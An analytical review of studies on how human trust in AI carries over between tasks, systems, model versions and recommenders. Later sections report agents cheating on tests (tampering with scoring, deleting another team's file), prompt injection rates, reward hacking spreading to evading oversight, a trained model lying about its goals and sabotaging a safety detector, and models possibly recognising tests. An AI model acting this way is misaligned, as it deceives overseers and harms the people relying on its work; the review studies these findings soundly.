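Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied 32 people in two settings. In the first, a real robot with an arm picked up household objects and moved around a mock studio flat. In the second, participants rode in a simulated self-driving car in virtual reality as it parked or dealt with junctions. Participants sorted the twelve tasks in each setting by type and difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot or car to do three of them. After watching it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, they rated the three again.

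Participants' trust carried over much more between similar tasks. In the household setting, their trust in a task of the same type as the one they had just watched differed from their trust in the watched task by 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. The demonstrations also changed their ratings more for tasks of the same type.

Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust also moved between types, because ratings of the other type changed too. This conclusion is less secure, since they define change as the size of the difference between two ratings, regardless of direction. Random variation in participants' ratings would therefore also have produced an average above zero.

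Among participants who saw the car succeed, trust also transferred more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in an easier task differed from their trust in the observed task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant at the 1% level. One participant who had seen the robot fail to get around a stationary object doubted that it could follow a moving one. This inference is reasonable if the same things are hard for robots as for people, which is the assumption behind human projection.

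Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot generally. Their answers had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the ones they had watched, but only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. Asking only whether they trusted the robot would therefore have mostly measured their trust in tasks like those it had just performed.

### A model of how trust spreads

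Soh and colleagues then built models to predict these ratings. One of them is a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from a few of its values by assuming that nearby points have similar values. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model converts the description of each task, such as picking up a glass cup, into 50 numbers that reflect how people use the words in it. It then reduces these numbers to a point in a three-dimensional space, so that each task has a location.
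2. Each task has a score for how capable the person thinks the robot is at it. A curve converts the score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.
3. The similarity of two tasks is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their points.
4. When the robot succeeds at a task, the model raises that task's score using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It raises the scores of other tasks in proportion to their similarity. Failures lower the scores in the same way.

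Suppose the first success someone sees raises the score of the observed task by 1. The score of a task at a distance of 0.5 then rises by 0.78, and that of a task at a distance of 2 by only 0.02. Similarity plays the same role here as the correlation *r* in the earlier calculation for two systems, but it describes what people expect rather than how the robot actually performs.

The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so these steps alone would not make trust move more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Soh and colleagues therefore gave the model imaginary past experiences, estimated from the ratings of many participants. A typical person in the model can then start out doubtful about hard tasks and need more evidence to overcome that.

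This model had an average error of 0.161, on the scale from 0 to 1, when predicting the household ratings of people whose data it had not used. A simpler model that gave each person a single level of trust for all tasks had an error of 0.182. For tasks left out of the data, the errors were 0.164 and 0.195 respectively, so the improvement was modest in both cases. A hybrid model that combined Bayes' rule with a neural network had a slightly lower average error in both settings, which suggests that people do not revise their trust purely by Bayes' rule.

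The model can also make absurd predictions. In one case, the robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. The model sensibly predicted fairly low trust in the robot's ability to pick up a banana (0.61) and high trust in its ability to go to the table (0.86). But it also predicted trust of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the wording resembled that of the other navigation tasks. No participant would make this mistake, but superficial similarity can mislead people in less obvious ways. For example, someone who trusts an assistant to correct emails may also trust its itinerary because it reads just as smoothly, even if it includes a museum that is closed.

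### From grammar to travel planning

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did the three tasks in random order and made ten decisions on each, for a total of 7,200 across all participants. Each time, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

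The reported carry-over of 3 to 4 points in every 10 may partly reflect differences between people. Some people are more optimistic about AI than others and would give higher ratings on both tasks even if nothing carried over. The lower figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for these differences, but the adjustment may be incomplete because each participant changed tasks only twice.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test. Participants who had just used a very accurate AI should have been about as optimistic by nature as those who had just used an inaccurate one. Any difference in their next starting beliefs would therefore be due to the AI's performance. Biswas and colleagues report that the AI's accuracy on the previous task had no significant effect when they used it in place of participants' beliefs, but that it did predict the next starting belief when they left those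 beliefs out. These sound like the same test with opposite results, so it is unclear how much of the carry-over came from the AI's performance.

Within each task, participants changed their minds slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian rule in which each new answer changes the belief by

(outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*).

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far on the task, and the starting belief counts as much as *n* earlier answers. If someone starts at 70% with an *n* of 9 and the AI's first answer is wrong, the rule lowers their belief by 70/10, or 7 points, to 63%. Participants typically moved about half as far, which would leave this person at about 66%.

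The researchers estimated *n* by asking participants beforehand how much a right or wrong answer would change their belief. The slow updating could therefore mean that people reacted too little to the evidence, or that they had overestimated how much they would react. Either way, an expectation from an earlier task lasts longer if people revise it slowly.

Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Those who already trusted automation more also started with higher expectations of the AI, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

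### Whether users should start afresh

The fact that an AI performs better on some tasks than others is not enough to justify Biswas and colleagues' premise that a rational user would start afresh on a new task. Every assistant might do worse on grammar than on picture questions, while the assistant that is best at grammar is also best at pictures. A user should then expect a lower success rate on grammar, but a good run on either task should raise the user's expectations for both.

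Starting afresh is right only if performance on the two tasks is uncorrelated across the AI systems a user might meet. Participants had no information about this correlation, though they knew the AI was the same throughout. If the correlation were about 0.3, carrying over 3 points in every 10 would be roughly right. By the earlier calculation, a long record on one task would then be about as informative as two direct checks on the other.

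Within the experiment, carrying over good impressions was a poor strategy. Each participant experienced each level of accuracy once, so after a task at 90%, the next had to be at 30% or 60%. Someone who knew this should have become more pessimistic after a success. But nobody told participants about the design, and real assistants don't follow it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether carry-over is a mistake outside the laboratory, which depends on how the abilities of real systems are correlated.

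A user can also have good reason to treat two tasks differently when they expect the same accuracy on both. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails. The students trusted it least with writing and sending an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5) and wanted it to ask for approval first (4.65 out of 5). They reacted less strongly when it checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher, because they could verify the answer. Some regretted delegating a task even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do.

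Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. This conclusion is compatible with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues describe. A student may expect the agent to write a good email because it just found the right file, and still want to read the email before it goes out. In the calculated account of trust, the student's estimate of performance carries over, but the threshold for acting on it is higher for the email than for the file search.

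### When another system fails

People also carry distrust from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about Arkansas cutting the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky would be to make similar mistakes, and the second group rated a person working for Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

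Longoni and colleagues found the same pattern for unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints, and among people who had trained or worked in technology. In one experiment, parents and pregnant women were also less willing to apply for family benefits in their own state if an algorithm would calculate them. The expectation of mistakes accounted for less than a third of this reluctance, and the rest had some other source, perhaps a dislike of having a machine make such decisions.

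Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so it is hard to tell whether participants generalized more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, or whether they already expected more mistakes from algorithms. In some experiments, participants also read that 35 to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, but this figure did not distinguish between calculations by people and by algorithms.

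Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) included the missing comparison in *The AI Double Standard*, though they studied misconduct instead of mistakes. Some participants read about an office assistant deliberately installing malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. Others read a version in which the assistant installs ordinary software. The first study had 720 participants and described an unnamed chatbot or human personal assistant. The second had 684 and called the assistant Ezal. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely the assistant's whole group was to act immorally.

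| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of the whole group, whether the assistants were chatbots or people. The damage was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, Ezal's misconduct made participants more suspicious of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

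Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and write that people judged AIs more harshly. Participants' ratings of AIs did worsen more than their ratings of humans, but even after reading about Ezal's misconduct, they thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. The second study also differed from the first in three ways: the assistant had a name, the groups were much broader, and participants rated both AIs and humans. The study therefore cannot show which change stopped a human assistant's misconduct from affecting how participants judged humans in general.

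Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, asked whether distrust also spreads to unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of this short paper, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use others on different prediction tasks. Richardson and colleagues propose that distrust spreads through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly people's belief in what they and an AI can achieve together. Someone let down by an algorithm's sales forecast might decide that they do not work well with algorithms, and so be reluctant to use the next one even if they thought it was quite different.

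### Explanations for the spread of distrust

Longoni and colleagues offer a different explanation based on outgroup homogeneity, psychologists' finding that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If people see AI systems as an outgroup, they will generalize more from one system's failure than from one person's. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people doing the same job (4.46). These ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected mistakes.

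Participants rated similarity after predicting the mistakes, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their predictions. Longoni and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment, where they told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This reduced the gap between algorithms and people from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The instructions came close to telling participants what to conclude, but the result still suggests that distrust spreads because people assume algorithms are alike.

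It does not show that people make this assumption *because* algorithms are an outgroup. They might equally make it because companies mass-produce software, or because news reports describe "AI" as if it were one thing. Researchers would need to compare algorithms with a human outgroup to separate these possibilities. The first study by Manoli and colleagues comes close, since few participants are likely to have been personal assistants. In that study, the effect of the misconduct spread about as much among people as among chatbots. Manoli and colleagues also favour the outgroup explanation but describe it as speculative.

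Several other explanations are possible:

- **Algorithm aversion.** Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing it make mistakes. Their finding concerns the algorithm that made the mistakes, not other algorithms. A general dislike of algorithms should also have survived the news that algorithms differ from one another, but the gap nearly disappeared.
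- **Lasting causes.** A person may make a mistake on a bad day, while a fault in a program will recur. Longoni and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found no support for it. However, they asked participants why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, including whether it was from intrinsic motivation, and not why the task had gone wrong. The explanation is still open, though it would also have to say why people expect a second algorithm to have the same fault.
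- **Convention.** *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* describes two studies with 1,199 participants. They judged algorithmic errors more harshly than human ones when told that humans conventionally made the decision. When told that algorithms conventionally made it, this bias shrank or vanished. Participants in the benefits experiments may have assumed that such calculations were normally a human job. But the two studies concerned the reaction to an error, not its spread to another system.
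- **Limited experience.** People have met thousands of humans but only a few AI systems. In the Bayesian rule, *n* is then very large for humans and small for AIs, so the same event should change beliefs about AIs much more.

I find the last explanation of the results in the table the most promising. Participants already knew a lot about humans in general, so one story about Ezal added almost nothing, but they knew much less about personal assistants. Longoni and colleagues did find that participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference to the spread of distrust, but the quiz didn't measure how many systems they had used. If limited experience is the cause, the effect should weaken as people use more AI systems, even if they still see them all as outsiders.

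Distrust also stopped spreading to the second algorithm when a person would make the final decision with its help. Longoni and colleagues argue that people do not see a human and an algorithm working together as an outgroup. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may be unjustified in generalizing distrust more across algorithms than across people, since government agencies buy or build their systems separately. But separate contractors can use the same methods or similar data. If AI systems are more alike than people are, one system's failure should affect expectations of other systems more than one person's failure affects expectations of other people. People's belief that AI systems are alike needs to be checked against measurements of the systems.

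### Whether good experience spreads too

The experiments on separate systems all concern bad experiences. Longoni and colleagues described only failures, Manoli and colleagues compared misconduct with ordinary conduct, and Richardson and colleagues studied poor performance. None of them shows whether good experiences with one assistant make people trust a rival's product more. The homogeneity explanation implies that they should, because if all AI systems seem alike, a good one is as informative about the rest as a bad one. Manoli and colleagues mention research in which friendly contact with one member of an outgroup often improved people's view of the whole group.

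There is more evidence about trust transferring between tasks than between systems. In a study by Soh and colleagues, participants who saw a robot succeed at a task became more willing to trust it with similar tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that higher beliefs carried over, but by fitting a single straight line to high and low beliefs, they assumed that good and bad impressions carry over equally.

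Even a perfectly rational person would react differently to one success and one failure. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 90% of the time and *n* is 9. Under the Bayesian rule, a correct first answer raises this estimate by 1 percentage point and a wrong one lowers it by 9. This may partly explain why people in Vafa and colleagues' experiment revised their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones. A fair comparison would use whole records, such as those of one assistant that did 20 points better than people expected and another that did 20 points worse.

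Short written stories, or vignettes, are also a limited guide to what users do. Participants in the studies by Longoni and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues read a few paragraphs and immediately rated their opinions. None of them lost any benefits, and someone who badly needs money may apply for it whatever they think of the algorithm. In several of the benefits stories, most of the algorithm's calculations were wrong, whereas users of a real assistant usually see occasional mistakes among many good answers.

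Biswas and colleagues came closer to real use by letting people delegate decisions and paying them a bonus for good performance. But they also showed participants the right answer after every decision, which travellers and patients rarely get to see. Researchers could learn more by having people use a good or a bad assistant at work for several weeks, then giving them another company's assistant and recording how often they check its answers.

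## How far reliability and conduct carry over between AI systems

In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people expected one state's algorithm to repeat another's mistakes largely because they assumed that algorithms are alike. Other researchers have measured how alike AI systems are, mostly by testing language models, and their results differ for competence and conduct. Competence is how well a system can do a task. Conduct is what it does when it could get a good result by cheating, or when someone tries to misuse it. A competent programming assistant might still delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and a count of passed tests would not show this.

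### Scores on different tasks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of language models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had complete results for 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, instruction following and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

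Zhu then predicted models' scores on each of the four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and a more detailed summary of the scores raised this only to 81%. The eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, so predicting professional work from academic tests alone would probably be harder.

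This supports transferring trust in competence from one task to another. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for two systems, a correlation of 0.79 would make a long record on one task as informative as about 33 direct checks on another. The correlation also gives reason to doubt Biswas and colleagues' premise that a rational user would start afresh on each new task.

However, the correlation arises partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' general ability. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall. A user choosing between two assistants released in the same month may therefore learn less from their scores on other tasks than the figure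 of 0.79 suggests.

A high correlation does not show how often any model is right. Even the leading models failed some of the easy visual questions in Humanity's First Exam.

Some tasks fit the general pattern less well, including τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations where the user can also take actions. In an exploratory analysis, its loading (the strength of its link) on the factor that the four work benchmarks shared was 0.50, compared with 0.84 for a benchmark of professional tasks. The plausible range for τ²-Bench's loading is wide, from 0.10 to 0.78, so it may be less unusual than it looks.

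*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a more striking exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge. But it included correlations calculated from as few as five models. With five models, a result of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89, so it would be rash to conclude that the two abilities are unrelated.

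*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. This result agrees with Zhu's but adds little independent support, since both analyses used data from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis.

A rival assistant that scores well on other benchmarks will probably do well at the user's task too, whatever their previous assistant was like. Even without scores, Zhu could predict 46% of the variation on the work benchmarks from the models' release timing and scale. Two assistants released at about the same time are therefore likely to be closer in ability than two released years apart.

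### Shared mistakes

Two assistants with the same success rate might make completely different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

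Random choice is a low standard, because a tempting wrong answer can attract two models that have little else in common. But some pairs matched much more often than others, and Kim and colleagues looked for features that predicted this:

- **Company.** Models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second.
- **Architecture.** Models with the same basic design matched about 8 points more often on the second leaderboard. The first did not have this information for all its models.
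- **Accuracy.** More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13 points more often than two average models.

Errors in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models share more of their mistakes. If the key is wrong on a question, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so these miscounted answers would make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes.

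Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so a shared developer could not explain it. They also adjusted for chance agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which already gives 82% agreement. Their measure of similarity is

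(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for independent models. It also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option. The most accurate models were the most similar, and harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40). A standard formula shows how much independent information *n* models provide when their errors have an average correlation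 of *ρ*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For the three models from different companies, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Asking all three therefore gave little more information than asking one, at least about how often such models are wrong.

If an assistant regularly gets one kind of question wrong, another of similar ability may well do the same. A user who has learned to distrust the first assistant on those questions therefore has reason to distrust the second on them too. Shared errors also make the second assistant less useful as a check on the first. For example, a patient who asks two assistants whether two medicines are safe together should be less reassured by their agreement than by agreement between two independent experts.

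Polling more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Shared mistakes may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, because the vote also included weaker models.

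Shared judgements can also affect people who never chose an AI system. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but applicants whom one model underrated could not count on another to rate them higher.

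Some evidence suggests that language models are more alike than people are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between them. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from separate research. However, Longoni and colleagues' participants were judging software that calculates benefits, and such software may vary much more than language models do.

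*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of the two best, Claude and Gemini. The eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the reverse trend, with better models making more similar errors. The 2026 paper used a different measure, the size of each model's errors on each task, and its result for the best models comes from only one pair. Still, a user cannot assume that two good assistants will share most of their mistakes on every kind of task.

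### Cheating and company names

Leading models may be similar in ability and in many of their errors, but they differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of this for 20 models working as agents. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

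Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which each model cheated and averages it over the scenarios. It keeps the test items private so they do not end up in training data. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
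| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

Knowing only that Google made a model would tell a user little about how often it cheats. The company name is still some evidence, because the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences in rate may not be meaningful, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between Google's two models.

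A second test found similar results at the extremes but different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The chance of cheating on CheatBench was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best result, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. These rates depend on the temptations each test includes, so neither test measures how often an assistant will cheat in ordinary use.

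Good conduct in one respect may not carry over to another. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that such attacks succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two other Gemini 4 models. Faisal ranks Google's newest models among the strongest on this test, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might reasonably prefer one model for reading email from strangers and another for writing and testing software.

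A model's competence doesn't reliably predict its conduct either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with more intensive training in reasoning took shortcuts more consistently, and not because they had misunderstood the task. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more capable than the OpenAI models in that study, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

The results weaken the case for transferring trust in conduct across systems, even between two models from the same company. They come from Gray Swan (2026), which has a commercial interest in AI safety and sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it funds its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. A good record in tests may also not hold in use if models can recognise tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that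 they may be able to.

### New versions of a model

A new version can inherit its predecessor's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two related models from Meta, Llama 3.1 70B and a later 90B model that also handles images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues suggest that Meta built the later model from the older one. A user who had learned which of the older model's answers to double-check could have applied most of that knowledge to the later model.

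However, repeating a training method does not guarantee the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, changing only the random seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The 97% for the Llama models is a different measure, so the figures are not directly comparable. Together, the two results suggest that how much carries over depends on the particular update and cannot be determined from the version number.

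Newer models tend to be more capable, so a user has some reason to expect the next version to be as competent as the last. But conduct can change sharply between versions. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Someone who refused to use Opus 5.5 for unsupervised work because they had caught Opus 5 cheating might be too suspicious. If the rate had risen instead, someone who kept relying on the product because of its name would have trusted it too much.

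Developers report changes in conduct between versions. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that GPT-5 showed substantial improvements in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and resistance to misuse. Even if the changes were improvements, a user who had learned how much to discount the old model's praise would have had to relearn how much to discount the new model's.

When an AI system is updated, the evidence supports transferring trust in its competence more than trust in its conduct. Someone who uses a system to check grammar can reasonably expect the next version to place commas correctly, but its makers may have changed how readily it expresses uncertainty or whether it rewrites a sentence without permission.

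### Narrow training and conduct on other tasks

Training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly on others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals and gave false accounts of its goals, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

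The researchers then tried to correct the model by training it on human feedback. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. They had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell dramatically, while strict warnings against cheating made the other misconduct worse. The Decoder reports the theory that a model which learns to cheat despite a prohibition also learns to break other rules. If so, the same cheating could indicate wider problems in one model but not in another, depending on how their developers trained them.

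Other experiments have found narrower effects. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on cheating that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the results may not apply to very different tasks. In *reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models to cheat in varied programming environments. The models also cheated in new environments with a different structure, but they did not show the extreme misconduct seen in Anthropic's experiment.

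TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a similar argument from Gray Swan about the models it tests. A model can learn in training to pass a check without doing the task, and Gray Swan thinks this is a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher. The experiments make this plausible, especially for similar tasks. But the researchers deliberately trained their models to cheat, and a released model that cheats occasionally may have a more limited fault.

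Bad conduct on one task is stronger evidence about conduct on other tasks than good conduct is. If an assistant invents a source for a report, the user has some reason to watch it more closely when it books a hotel. A year of honest conversation is much weaker evidence about how it will behave as a programming agent, since Anthropic's partly corrected model also behaved well in conversation.

Suppose that one assistant in ten cheats on half of its programming tasks but behaves perfectly in conversation, and the rest never cheat. However many good conversations a user has, the chance that their assistant is one that cheats remains 10%. If the user carefully checked five of its programming tasks and found no cheating, that chance would fall to about 0.3%.

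## Trust passed on through developers, auditors and other AI agents

Few users have the time or skill to check five programming tasks carefully. Most rely on a source that has already judged the system, such as its maker, an auditor, a friend or another AI system. Whether this is sensible depends partly on whether trust is transitive, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A should trust C.

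### The case against transitivity

Reliance is transitive. In an example from *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a passenger relies on a pilot to fly from New York to London, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane. The passenger therefore relies on the ground crew too, knowingly or not. But trust is not always transitive, because one person can trust another and still distrust someone the other trusts.

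Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to accounts of trust in computer security that let B add to the list of those A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. Suppose Alice trusts Bob but believes Rob is an attacker. If trust were transitive, Alice would trust Rob as soon as Bob did, and if Bob didn't tell her, she might find out too late.

Showing that transitive trust would be dangerous does not show that trust is intransitive. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, therefore tries to prove that trust is transitive and looks at where the proof fails. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. When Carol tells Alice something, Alice reasons that Bob would believe it, so she should too. This wrongly assumes that Carol's words mean the same to Alice and Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the only backup of Bob's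 encryption key and is about to lose power while he is offline. She asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain number. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice now believes that the number is the key. Carol has done what Bob trusted her to do. She and Bob have deceived Alice, but Bob has not betrayed Alice's trust, because he said nothing to her and her false belief comes from trusting Carol.

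In another of Christianson's examples, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car well. Carol did so because she is attracted to Bob, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was honest, but his experience was poor evidence of how Carol would treat anyone else. Similarly, a colleague who pays for a company's best model may honestly recommend its assistant to someone who will use a weaker, free version.

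### Doing a task and judging others

Once the task is specified, "A trusts B" and "B trusts C" often concern different tasks, so they do not form a chain. For example, Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, not to repair her car. Likewise, a user whose grammar assistant recommends a medical system needs evidence about the assistant's recommendations, such as how well its past recommendations worked for similar people.

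People seem to notice this difference when they share secrets. Overcoming Bias' *The transitivity of trust* gives the example of a close friend who asks to share a secret with one of their own friends. If each of them had a 1% chance of leaking it, the total risk would be only about 2%, but the post suggests that most people would feel much less secure. One possible explanation in the post is that people doubt the judgement of those they trust. The post reports no experiment, but the reaction makes sense because a discreet person can still misjudge whether others are discreet.

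### The discounting rule

Even when B is a good judge, A may want to give B's opinion less weight than B does. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope set out rules for this in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Someone with *r* good experiences and *s* bad ones has a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). For example, eighteen good experiences and no bad ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

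Under the discounting rule, A's belief in B as a recommender multiplies B's belief in C:

belief of A in C = (belief of A in B) × (belief of B in C).

Suppose a user has a belief of 0.9 in an auditor's reports, the auditor has a belief of 0.9 in the developer's test results, and the developer has a belief of 0.9 that the assistant will do a task correctly. The user's belief in the assistant is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Any disbelief the developer has in the assistant is also multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9, and the rest becomes uncertainty.

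If the other 0.1 at each link is uncertainty, the remaining 0.27 is also uncertainty, not a 27% chance of failure. The user divides it between success and failure using a base rate. If similar assistants do the task correctly half the time, the estimated chance of success is 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 86%. By the formula for experiences, the user's opinion is as strong as one based on about five good direct experiences, down from 18 for the opinion at each link.

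Jøsang and colleagues also consider how A should treat a recommender, B, whom A distrusts. Suppose A's belief in B is 0.1 and A's disbelief is 0.8, while B's belief in C is 0.8 and B's disbelief is 0.1, leaving an uncertainty of 0.1 in each case. Under the discounting rule, A mostly ignores B and has an uncertainty of 0.91 about C. Under an alternative rule, A assumes that a distrusted recommender says the opposite of the truth, and has a disbelief in C of 0.65. The alternative would be appropriate for judging a reviewer who takes money to praise bad products, but not one who is merely careless.

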